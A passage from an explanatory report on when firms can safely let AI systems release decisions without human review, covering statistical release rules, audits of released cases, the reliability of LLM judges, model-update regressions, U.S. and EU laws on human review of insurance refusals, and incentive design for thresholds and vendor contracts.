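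One judgement can apply to several rules. If an answer passes on the third attempt, every rule with that threshold that allows at least three attempts would have released it. The judgement does not apply to rules with other thresholds, because the system might have released a different answer under them.

Without the correction, if all 30 rules were exactly at the limit, independent tests at 10 percent risk would have a 96 percent chance of approving at least one. The real tests overlap, so the chance would be lower. The correction makes each test harder to pass. A rule tested on its own at 10 percent risk needs 45 clean answers, while the first of 30 rules to pass needs 88 if it allows all ten attempts and 118 if it allows fewer.

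The general method comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), which tests each candidate setting, corrects for the number of tests, and returns every setting that passes. Cho and Sun add a way to collect the expert judgements. They prove that the chosen rule stays within the error limit with a probability of at least 90 percent, even though the firm uses the same pilot data to approve the rules and to choose among them. The proof doesn't require calibrated scores.

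The guarantee requires that the pilot cases come independently from the same mix as later cases, and that the expert's verdict is the standard that matters. Above all, it no longer applies if, after the pilot, the firm changes the model that writes the answers, the verifier or the way they run.

### The financial-question study

Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. For example, the system might have to pick the year in which a division sold the most products and then calculate the growth in its service sales. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and a stronger model, GPT-6-luna, scored them. On the first attempt, 53.6 percent of answers were right, and by the tenth, 88.7 percent were. Releasing all the answers from the tenth attempt would therefore have broken the 5 percent limit.

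The researchers set aside 1,000 questions for the final test and drew pilot questions from the other 7,495. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each number of evaluations. For comparison, they used simple rules that need no expert evaluations and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Method | Expert evaluations | Automation rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
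| Cho and Sun | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun | 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| Cho and Sun | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | None | 1.30% | 0% |

The automation rates in the upper rows are averages of all-or-nothing results. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved nothing in 27 of the 30 repetitions. In the other three, it approved the rule that releases an answer as soon as it gets a perfect score, within ten attempts. That rule released 25 percent of the test questions, so the average over all 30 repetitions is the 2.50 percent in the table. With 5,000 evaluations, the method approved the same rule in 29 of the 30 repetitions. The system was no better with more evaluations, but the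 firm was more likely to be able to justify a rule that had been good all along.

The error rate is steady for a similar reason. Nearly every row reflects the same three errors on the same test questions. A quarter of 1,000 questions is 250 released answers, and three errors in 250 is 1.20 percent. The exact calculation then puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3.1 percent, still within the 5 percent limit.

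A firm that guessed the rule "one perfect score within ten attempts" would have had the 25 percent rate immediately, with no evaluations. The simple rules in the comparison did worse partly because they required several consecutive high scores, and an answer rarely gets three perfect scores in a row. But the firm could not have known from the scores alone that a threshold of 1.00 was safe and 0.95 was not.

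The method also used most of its evaluations on rules it could not approve. It assigned the three thresholds equally often, but far more answers passed at 0.90 and 0.95 than at 1.00. The published rates imply that at most about one evaluation in eight was of an answer with a perfect score. Testing fewer thresholds would have required fewer evaluations but might have left out the best one.

The study's "expert" answers came from the benchmark rather than from staff reviewing cases. Cho and Sun revised the benchmark's answers with the help of an AI coding tool, and a researcher settled the ambiguous cases. Their automatic grader had marked 25,117 of 84,950 answers as correct, and the review raised that number to 70,202. If the review was too generous, the true error rate is higher than 1.20 percent. The study also didn't measure how much time the evaluations would take. If a reviewer handles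 500 cases a month, as in the earlier example, 5,000 evaluations would take one person ten months.

### When the evidence falls short

On 1,676 harder questions, Cho and Sun's method approved no rule at the 5 percent error limit in any repetition, even with 800 evaluations. A firm using it would have sent every case to people, although the rule requiring a perfect score within ten attempts had an error rate of only 1.48 percent on the pilot questions. With a 10 percent limit, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. Cho and Sun found no wrong answers among those released, but the rule released only about 29 answers on a 200-question test. By the rule of three, 29 correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as about 10 percent.

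The number of evaluations needed depends most on the gap between the true error rate and the limit. Cho and Sun simulated systems with identical automation rates and an error limit of 10 percent. When the true error rate was 5 percent, 600 evaluations gave a 90 percent chance of reaching the target automation rate. At 9 percent, it took 16,300. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Cho and Sun also prove that in the worst case no procedure can avoid this, however many times the firm runs the AI, because the runs show how often answers pass, but only an expert can tell whether they are right.

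Better software therefore gets more cases right and also needs less checking to show that it does, so a firm could reasonably spend money on accuracy before evaluations.

The method has the same weakness as any accuracy target that applies to released cases as a whole. In the worked example, with a 5 percent limit and enough evaluations, it would select the 80 percent touchless rate over 65 percent. A firm can avoid this by testing each added group separately against its own break-even rate, but this requires more evaluations.

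### Why released cases produce no verdict

Once a group has gone touchless, routine review no longer produces human decisions to check the system against. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a small-loans company that wanted to test an AI system against its loan officers. The company could check whether borrowers repaid loans that officers had granted and the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment records for loans that officers had refused and the AI would have granted, because those loans were never made.

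Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The 2017 paper that named it, quoted in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), describes the recorded outcomes as "themselves a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". Its main example is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

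With escalation, by contrast, the missing verdicts are on the cases the software decides itself, because people review only the cases it passes to them. At a touchless rate of 65 percent, the department in the worked example reviews 3,500 cases a month, and the software's answer is right in 2,750 of them. The department's records therefore contain 2,750 apparently needless escalations and none of the 70 errors in the cases that went out without review. Even a careful manager will find many reasons in those records to lower the threshold and none to raise it.

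Complaints fill the gap only partly, as the appeals against health insurers' refusals showed. The reliable way to get the missing verdicts is a sample audit, in which people check a random share of released cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) contrasts studies of a fixed set of old records with studies in which the decision-maker can choose which outcomes to collect. An audit puts a firm in the second position. The sample has to be random, because a firm that checks only large payments or low scores learns little about the rest.

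### Audits as measurement

American states audit unemployment benefit decisions in this way. Under a U.S. Department of Labor programme, each state draws random samples of paid and refused claims every week, and independent investigators check whether each decision was right. Because the samples include refused claims, states can also measure wrongful refusals. The department sets the yearly sample of paid claims at 480 for most states and 360 for the ten smallest.

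These samples give a useful but rough figure. A specimen of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Paid Claims Accuracy Annual Report*, for an invented "State ZZ", uses 383 audited claims to estimate that overpayments are 11.6 percent of the money paid, plus or minus 3.5 points. A state that audits 480 claims a year has only 120 per quarter, for which the margin would be nearly six points, so it could not tell whether a three-point change from one quarter to the next was real.

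An audit's reliability also depends on how accurate its auditors are, and some firms now use a language model as the auditor. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes automated judges at Meta that assess customers' conversations with merchants' AI agents. The paper scores a judge by its net detection rate, the share of real failures it flags minus the share of good conversations it flags by mistake. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.

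The automated judges had been in use for over a year before anyone measured them this way. On failures caused by the agent itself, they scored −0.022, no better than chance, although each component had looked acceptable on its own. After repeated audits and revisions, the score rose to 0.550. Human reviewers, assessed by the same auditors, scored 0.611 on those failures. On failures caused by missing information from the merchant, the human reviewers scored 0.553 and the automated judges 0.686. The study covers one company, and Luo and Gao give no margins of error, so the comparison between human reviewers and automated judges is uncertain, more so than the finding that the judges started near zero.

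A firm that knows how often its auditors miss errors and raise false alarms can correct its measured error rate. Suppose auditors catch half the errors and wrongly flag 2 percent of the right answers. In a group with a 10 percent error rate, they flag 6.8 percent of cases. Subtracting 2 percentage points and dividing by 0.48, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, gives the true 10 percent. But the correction also magnifies chance variation, so the firm needs roughly four times as many audited cases to match the precision of the uncorrected rate.

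In Luo and Gao's procedure, the first human reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the automated verdict, and disagreements go to a more senior reviewer. Staff also get test cases with known answers, mixed unannounced into their normal work. Late in the study, the human labels no longer disagreed with the auditors' labels at all. Luo and Gao treated this as a sign that the measurement had stopped working, and advised against reporting any score for people after that point.

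### Quarterly targets and model updates

A department that audits 100 released cases a month needs three months to collect the 299 error-free cases that support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, and two and a half years to collect the 2,995 needed for 0.1 percent. Audits also take time to complete. The standard for the unemployment audits is to finish 95 percent of cases within 90 days, so a state may not have all the results for one quarter until the end of the next. By then, a manager with quarterly targets may have raised the touchless rate again.

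Small audits are also slow to detect a rising error rate. Suppose the error rate among released cases doubles from 1 to 2 percent, and the department raises an alarm when its monthly audit of 100 cases finds four or more errors. It would have a 14 percent chance of raising the alarm in any one month.

The software a firm tested in its pilot can also change without the firm doing anything. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), companies that provide language models over the internet change the models, their safety rules and the systems that run them without changing the address customers' programs connect to. A new version may be better on average and still do worse on cases that matter to the firm. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how well a document answers a search query. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5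 Flash, the rate of regressions, where the newer model failed at something the older one could do, was 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another.

Firms can't yet predict which cases a model will handle worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested warning signs such as a shift in the probabilities a model gives its own answers. On one set of coding problems, that shift scored 0.80 for one update of the Qwen models and 0.59 for the next, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of cases an agent escalates can also jump, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found escalation thresholds 38 points apart in two models of the same family.

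A firm can at least find saved requests that a new version handles differently. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same saved requests and counting how often the outcome changes, for example from escalating to answering. If the outcome changes for 2 percent of 10,000 requests, people have 200 to review. The test misses requests that both versions answer without escalating, even if their answers differ, so *RADE* also checks correctness and adds a new set of unfamiliar cases.

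Saved expert verdicts make that check quick for some kinds of work. If an expert has recorded the correct total of an invoice, software can compare every later version's total with it. If the expert only judged that a letter to a customer was acceptable, someone has to read the new version's letter.

Whether evidence is worth its cost depends on how long it stays valid. Suppose the invented department spends $25,000 on 5,000 evaluations at $5 each and gets a rule like the one in Cho and Sun's study. The rule releases 25 percent of the department's 10,000 monthly cases without review, and 1.2 percent of the released cases are wrong. The department saves $12,500 a month on reviews and pays $3,000 for errors, so it recovers the $25,000 in under three months. If the provider replaces the model every quarter and the department has to repeat the evaluations each time, it barely breaks even.

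The same department, auditing 100 cases a month, would audit at most about 300 cases for any one version, so it could not show an error rate much below 1 percent, however good the software was. To show a rate of 0.1 percent within a quarter, it would have to audit about 1,000 cases a month and find no errors.

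## Which laws and working practices limit cuts to review?

A manager with a quarterly target may not want to spend time on audits. The kind of case determines whether they can cut review without audits. In health insurance, several laws require a clinician to decide refusals, whatever the insurer's touchless rate. Very few laws require a person to look at an invoice, so a firm that wants a limit has to set its own.

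### Refusing care in Arizona and California

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect after 30 June 2026. Before a health insurer refuses a provider's claim or prior authorisation because the treatment is not medically necessary, the law requires the insurer's medical director to review the refusal individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

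An earlier Arizona House version of the act would have banned using AI to refuse claims or prior authorisations, but the enacted text doesn't mention AI. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) nevertheless presents the act as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, and for refusals on medical necessity that is roughly its effect. Because the act doesn't mention AI, it also applies to simple software such as Cigna's PxDx list. Cigna's batch signing, as former employees described it, would not count as individual review.

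Individual review is expensive. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals in two months, at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 78 full-time doctors. The cost may lead insurers to stop questioning cheap treatments. But the act sets no minimum time for a review, so a rushed one may be hard to prove, and it sets no penalty of its own.

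California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer that refuses care must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a law firm's note, concludes that the act appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment, so it seems to cover claims for past care as well as requests for care.

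The act also normally requires an insurer to decide a request within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. An insurer that has cut too many reviewers cannot let the queue grow or let software refuse the requests its remaining reviewers can't get to. It can hire more reviewers, approve more requests automatically, or give its reviewers less time for each case. Regulators can fine a health plan for each failure, and a plan that wilfully violates the act commits a crime (California Legislature, 2025).

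Lawyers could disagree about whether the act lets software approve care by itself, but the text better supports a reading that does not rule out automatic approvals. The ban on decisions by software lists denying, delaying and modifying care but not approving it, and another part of the act lets "health plan personnel" approve requests without requiring them to be clinicians. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the act as requiring a clinician for any determination of medical necessity, including one that leads to an approval. One sentence does reserve "a determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, but it refers back to a rule about denials and changes only.

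### Medicare Advantage

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage allow algorithms to assist but not replace a judgement about the patient. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued its 2023 rule, it explained that insurers must base decisions on "the circumstances of the specific individual" (quoted in Dobson). If an insurer expects to refuse a request as not medically necessary, a separate Medicare regulation requires a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise to review it first.

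In February 2024 CMS added answers to common questions, apparently in response to the lawsuits against insurers, according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. According to the main answer, which the AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, quotes, an algorithm breaks the rules if it decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes.

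CMS also lets an insurer use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, as nH Predict does, InsuranceNewsNet reported. But the insurer may not end care because of the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. naviHealth's alleged 1 percent margin would leave very little room for the reassessment to change the outcome. None of these rules requires a person to review an approval.

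### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across industries. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the result. An insurer could therefore refuse a claim for a cracked windscreen automatically, provided that automation is necessary for the contract and a person is available to intervene afterwards. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

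The EU's data-protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

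Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that a person can understand their limits, watch for a tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Another article requires the organisation using such a system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Article 14 does not require anyone to check each case before release, except that two people must normally confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

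The high-risk list includes decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not include ordinary insurance claims or invoices. The act might not have covered Robodebt, even though benefits decisions are on the list, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

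### Approvals, sign-offs and invoices

| Rule | Decisions that need a person | What the person must do | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | Refusing a provider's claim or request on medical necessity | Review each refusal with independent judgment | Open |
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on medical necessity | Consider the doctor's advice and the patient's history and circumstances | Probably open |
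| Medicare Advantage | Refusals on medical necessity | Judge the individual patient's case | Open |
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals, sometimes only if they ask afterwards | Have the power to change the result and consider the relevant data | In scope, but few people would contest one |
| AI Act Article 14 | Almost none case by case | Monitor, override and stop the system | Open, with oversight |

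The American rules let insurers automate approvals because the cost of a wrong approval falls mostly on the insurer, which has its own reasons to look for mistakes. This is reasonable for a blood test, but less so for an unnecessary operation, which can injure the patient, or when other people share the cost through premiums and taxes. An insurer that automates only approvals can also obey every law in the table and report a rising touchless rate while assigning too few reviewers to the remaining requests.

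California comes closest to regulating both approvals and refusals, because it requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically and to open the software to inspection. The review duty isn't limited to refusals, but the act doesn't require insurers to review a random sample of approvals.

No rule in the table sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Signing off without thought breaks the Arizona and California requirements and does not count as human review under the GDPR guidelines, but it is less clear whether a doctor who opens the file for thirty seconds meets these standards.

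A company's invoice falls outside all five. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, so a freelancer's invoice might in rare cases raise an Article 22 question. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in America to assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't require a person to open each invoice, and an automated three-way match can be one of those controls.

### The questions that insurance examiners ask

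American states regulate insurers, and their commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Twelve states began testing a set of questions about insurers' AI in March 2026. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to NAIC minutes (2026), some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire.

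For AI that affects consumers directly, the August 2026 draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* asks the insurer to discuss whether a human is in the loop, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it reduced staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question would have applied to CVS in 2019, when it had a plan to shrink its clinical team before its approval software was ready.

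A later draft, version 7.0, looks more closely at whether human review works. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners should consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that review is effective with measures such as override and escalation rates. An examiner would still need a sample of rechecked cases to interpret an override rate. The draft also directs examiners to ask for documents that support an insurer's answers.

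Evidence of that kind may be scarce. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, told the NAIC's working group in August that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

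The questions don't create new duties. The exhibits are optional, insurers' answers are confidential, and the NAIC (2025) cannot make states take part in the pilot. The working group planned to propose version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November 2026. Roughly half the states had adopted the NAIC's earlier model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Examiners can also apply existing law on unfair claims practices.

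Bank supervisors are taking a similar approach. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published an examination guide in September, with separate guidance on AI agents and third-party tools. In a January bulletin, Michigan's financial regulator said it expects financial institutions to avoid inaccurate or arbitrary decisions. The bulletin applies to the firms the regulator oversees, not to the state agency that ran MiDAS.

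### An error ceiling that takes priority over the rate

The law does not require human review of most released cases, so the practical limits on cutting review have to come from how a firm runs the work. The most direct limit is a maximum error rate for released cases. The firm sets that maximum and accepts whatever touchless rate results.

Hyperscience's customers can set a target accuracy and let the software work out the threshold. Cho and Sun's method is stricter because it sends every case to people until the firm has enough evidence for a release rule. It had a low automation rate and needed thousands of expert evaluations.

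Reporting an accuracy figure beside the touchless rate, as Scheer's benchmarks do, is a weaker safeguard than a ceiling on errors. A manager who receives a bonus for each measure can give up some of one to earn more from the other. With a ceiling, the manager earns no bonus for the touchless rate while errors are above the limit.

The ceiling should apply to each group of cases the department proposes to release, because a group with many errors can go unnoticed under an overall ceiling when the other cases are easy. An insurer also needs separate ceilings for wrong payments and wrong refusals.

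A ceiling also gives the department a reason not to find errors. If its own staff audit the released cases, they can stay under the ceiling by checking quickly. Mixing cases with known answers into the auditors' work, as Luo and Gao did at Meta, would expose hasty checking, though the test cases take work to prepare.

### Who approves a change to the threshold

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests giving the checking to someone else, but this does little good while the manager with the touchless target controls the threshold. Someone whose pay does not depend on the touchless rate should therefore approve changes to the threshold.

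Banks have a version of this rule. According to the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, people who challenge a model have stronger incentives to do so when they are separate from its developers and when their pay supports the challenge. The NAIC's version 7.0 likewise includes questions about whether validation is independent of development and which changes trigger approval or a new validation. Neither document is evidence that separate approval reduces errors, and applying the idea to touchless thresholds is a proposal that still needs testing.

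The main cost of the approval process is delay. In the worked example, if the software improves enough to get 96 percent of the next group right, releasing that group without review saves $1,500 a month, so a two-month approval process costs $3,000. Mistakenly raising the touchless rate while the software is still only 90 percent accurate loses $7,500 a month, or $45,000 if nobody notices for half a year. Leaving aside the approver's wages, a process that stops every mistaken increase saves money if more than about one proposal in sixteen is mistaken. An approver judged only on errors would have a reason to refuse everything, so the approver's targets should include the cost of review.

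The approval has to cover more than the threshold, because extra attempts, a wider matching tolerance or a new model version can also release more cases. Imsirovic told the working group about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of models on simulated cyberattacks. Performance improved by 59 percent when the institute raised the computing budget tenfold, with no retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. He also suggested that the level of approval should depend on the action, since an agent that looks up a policy can do less damage than one that issues a payment.

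### Triggers, and the people to act on them

A trigger is a result, agreed in advance, that sends cases back to people. For example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeatedly blocking actions. In manufacturing, the international standard ISO 2859-1 has long had similar rules. Inspectors switch to a stricter test when two of five consecutive batches fail, and return to the normal test after five in a row pass.

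Imsirovic applied the same idea to insurers. When monitoring finds a problem, he would check whether the company adjusted a threshold, limited the system's use or added human review, because "a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence." He also advised deciding in advance which changes to a model or its data should lead to new testing.

If a monthly audit covers 100 released cases and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, an alarm set at four errors would take about seven months on average to go off. An alarm set at three errors would take about three months, but it would also go off about once a year if the error rate stayed at 1 percent.

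In the worked example, a false alarm costs less than a missed rise in errors. If the department responds by sending the 97 percent group back to people for a month, reviewing those 1,500 cases costs $7,500 and prevents 45 errors worth $4,500, for a net cost of $3,000. If the error rate across the 6,500 released cases doubles, it costs about an extra $6,500 for every month that it goes unnoticed. The audit itself costs $500 a month.

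The trigger works only if there are reviewers to act on it. Those 1,500 cases are a month's work for three people, so the department has to keep three reviewers until it has the sampled results.

Keeping the reviewers costs less than their wages, provided they go on reviewing. If the software now gets 96 percent of the next group right, three reviewers cost $7,500 a month and prevent errors worth $6,000, a net cost of $1,500. Waiting two months for about 2,700 verdicts therefore costs $3,000, the same as the delay in approval, and the two can run at the same time. After release, reviewers kept in reserve cost the full $7,500 a month unless they have audits, appeals or difficult exceptions to work on. Where many experienced staff are close to retirement, as BCG expects at insurers, a firm could instead wait for people to leave and not replace them until the audits are done.

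No study cited here compares firms that waited for audit results before cutting review with firms that did not, so the case for waiting rests on the arithmetic and on a few cases of cutting too early. Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts are the closest example of the practice, but the bank acted partly because of pressure and was not following a rule it had set beforehand.

### Contracts that share the cost of errors

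Intercom cancels its $0.99 charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a wrong refund may cost the shop far more. Medicare has used a similar term with its recovery auditors, firms that look for wrongly paid claims and keep a share of what they recover. If the provider wins an appeal, the auditor has to return its fee.

Returning a fee only removes the gain from an error. A penalty would give the vendor a loss to avoid. Suppose the vendor earns $0.99 for each conversation its agent answers, nothing for an escalation, and pays a penalty D for each wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability p, the vendor does better to answer when

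p > 1 − 0.99/D.

This is the threshold formula from the worked example, with the fee in place of the review cost and the penalty in place of the error cost. If a staff reply costs the shop $5 and a wrong answer costs it $100, the best threshold for the shop is 95 percent. A penalty of $19.80 gives the vendor the same threshold, so the contract can remove the vendor's incentive to answer too often without charging it the full $100.

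The calculation assumes that every error is detected. If only half are, the penalty has to be $39.60, and if one in twenty is, it has to be $396. A vendor would probably refuse a $396 penalty or raise its price to cover it. The shop therefore needs a sample audit to enforce the clause, and both sides need to agree in advance on who decides that an answer was wrong. Otherwise the vendor may blame the shop's out-of-date returns policy, sometimes correctly.

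None of the agent contracts described earlier includes such a penalty, so this proposal is also untested. Buyers may find it easier to start with terms that let them discover errors, such as the right to test the system and notice of important updates. Imsirovic warned that even these terms can be much harder to obtain than controls a company runs itself.
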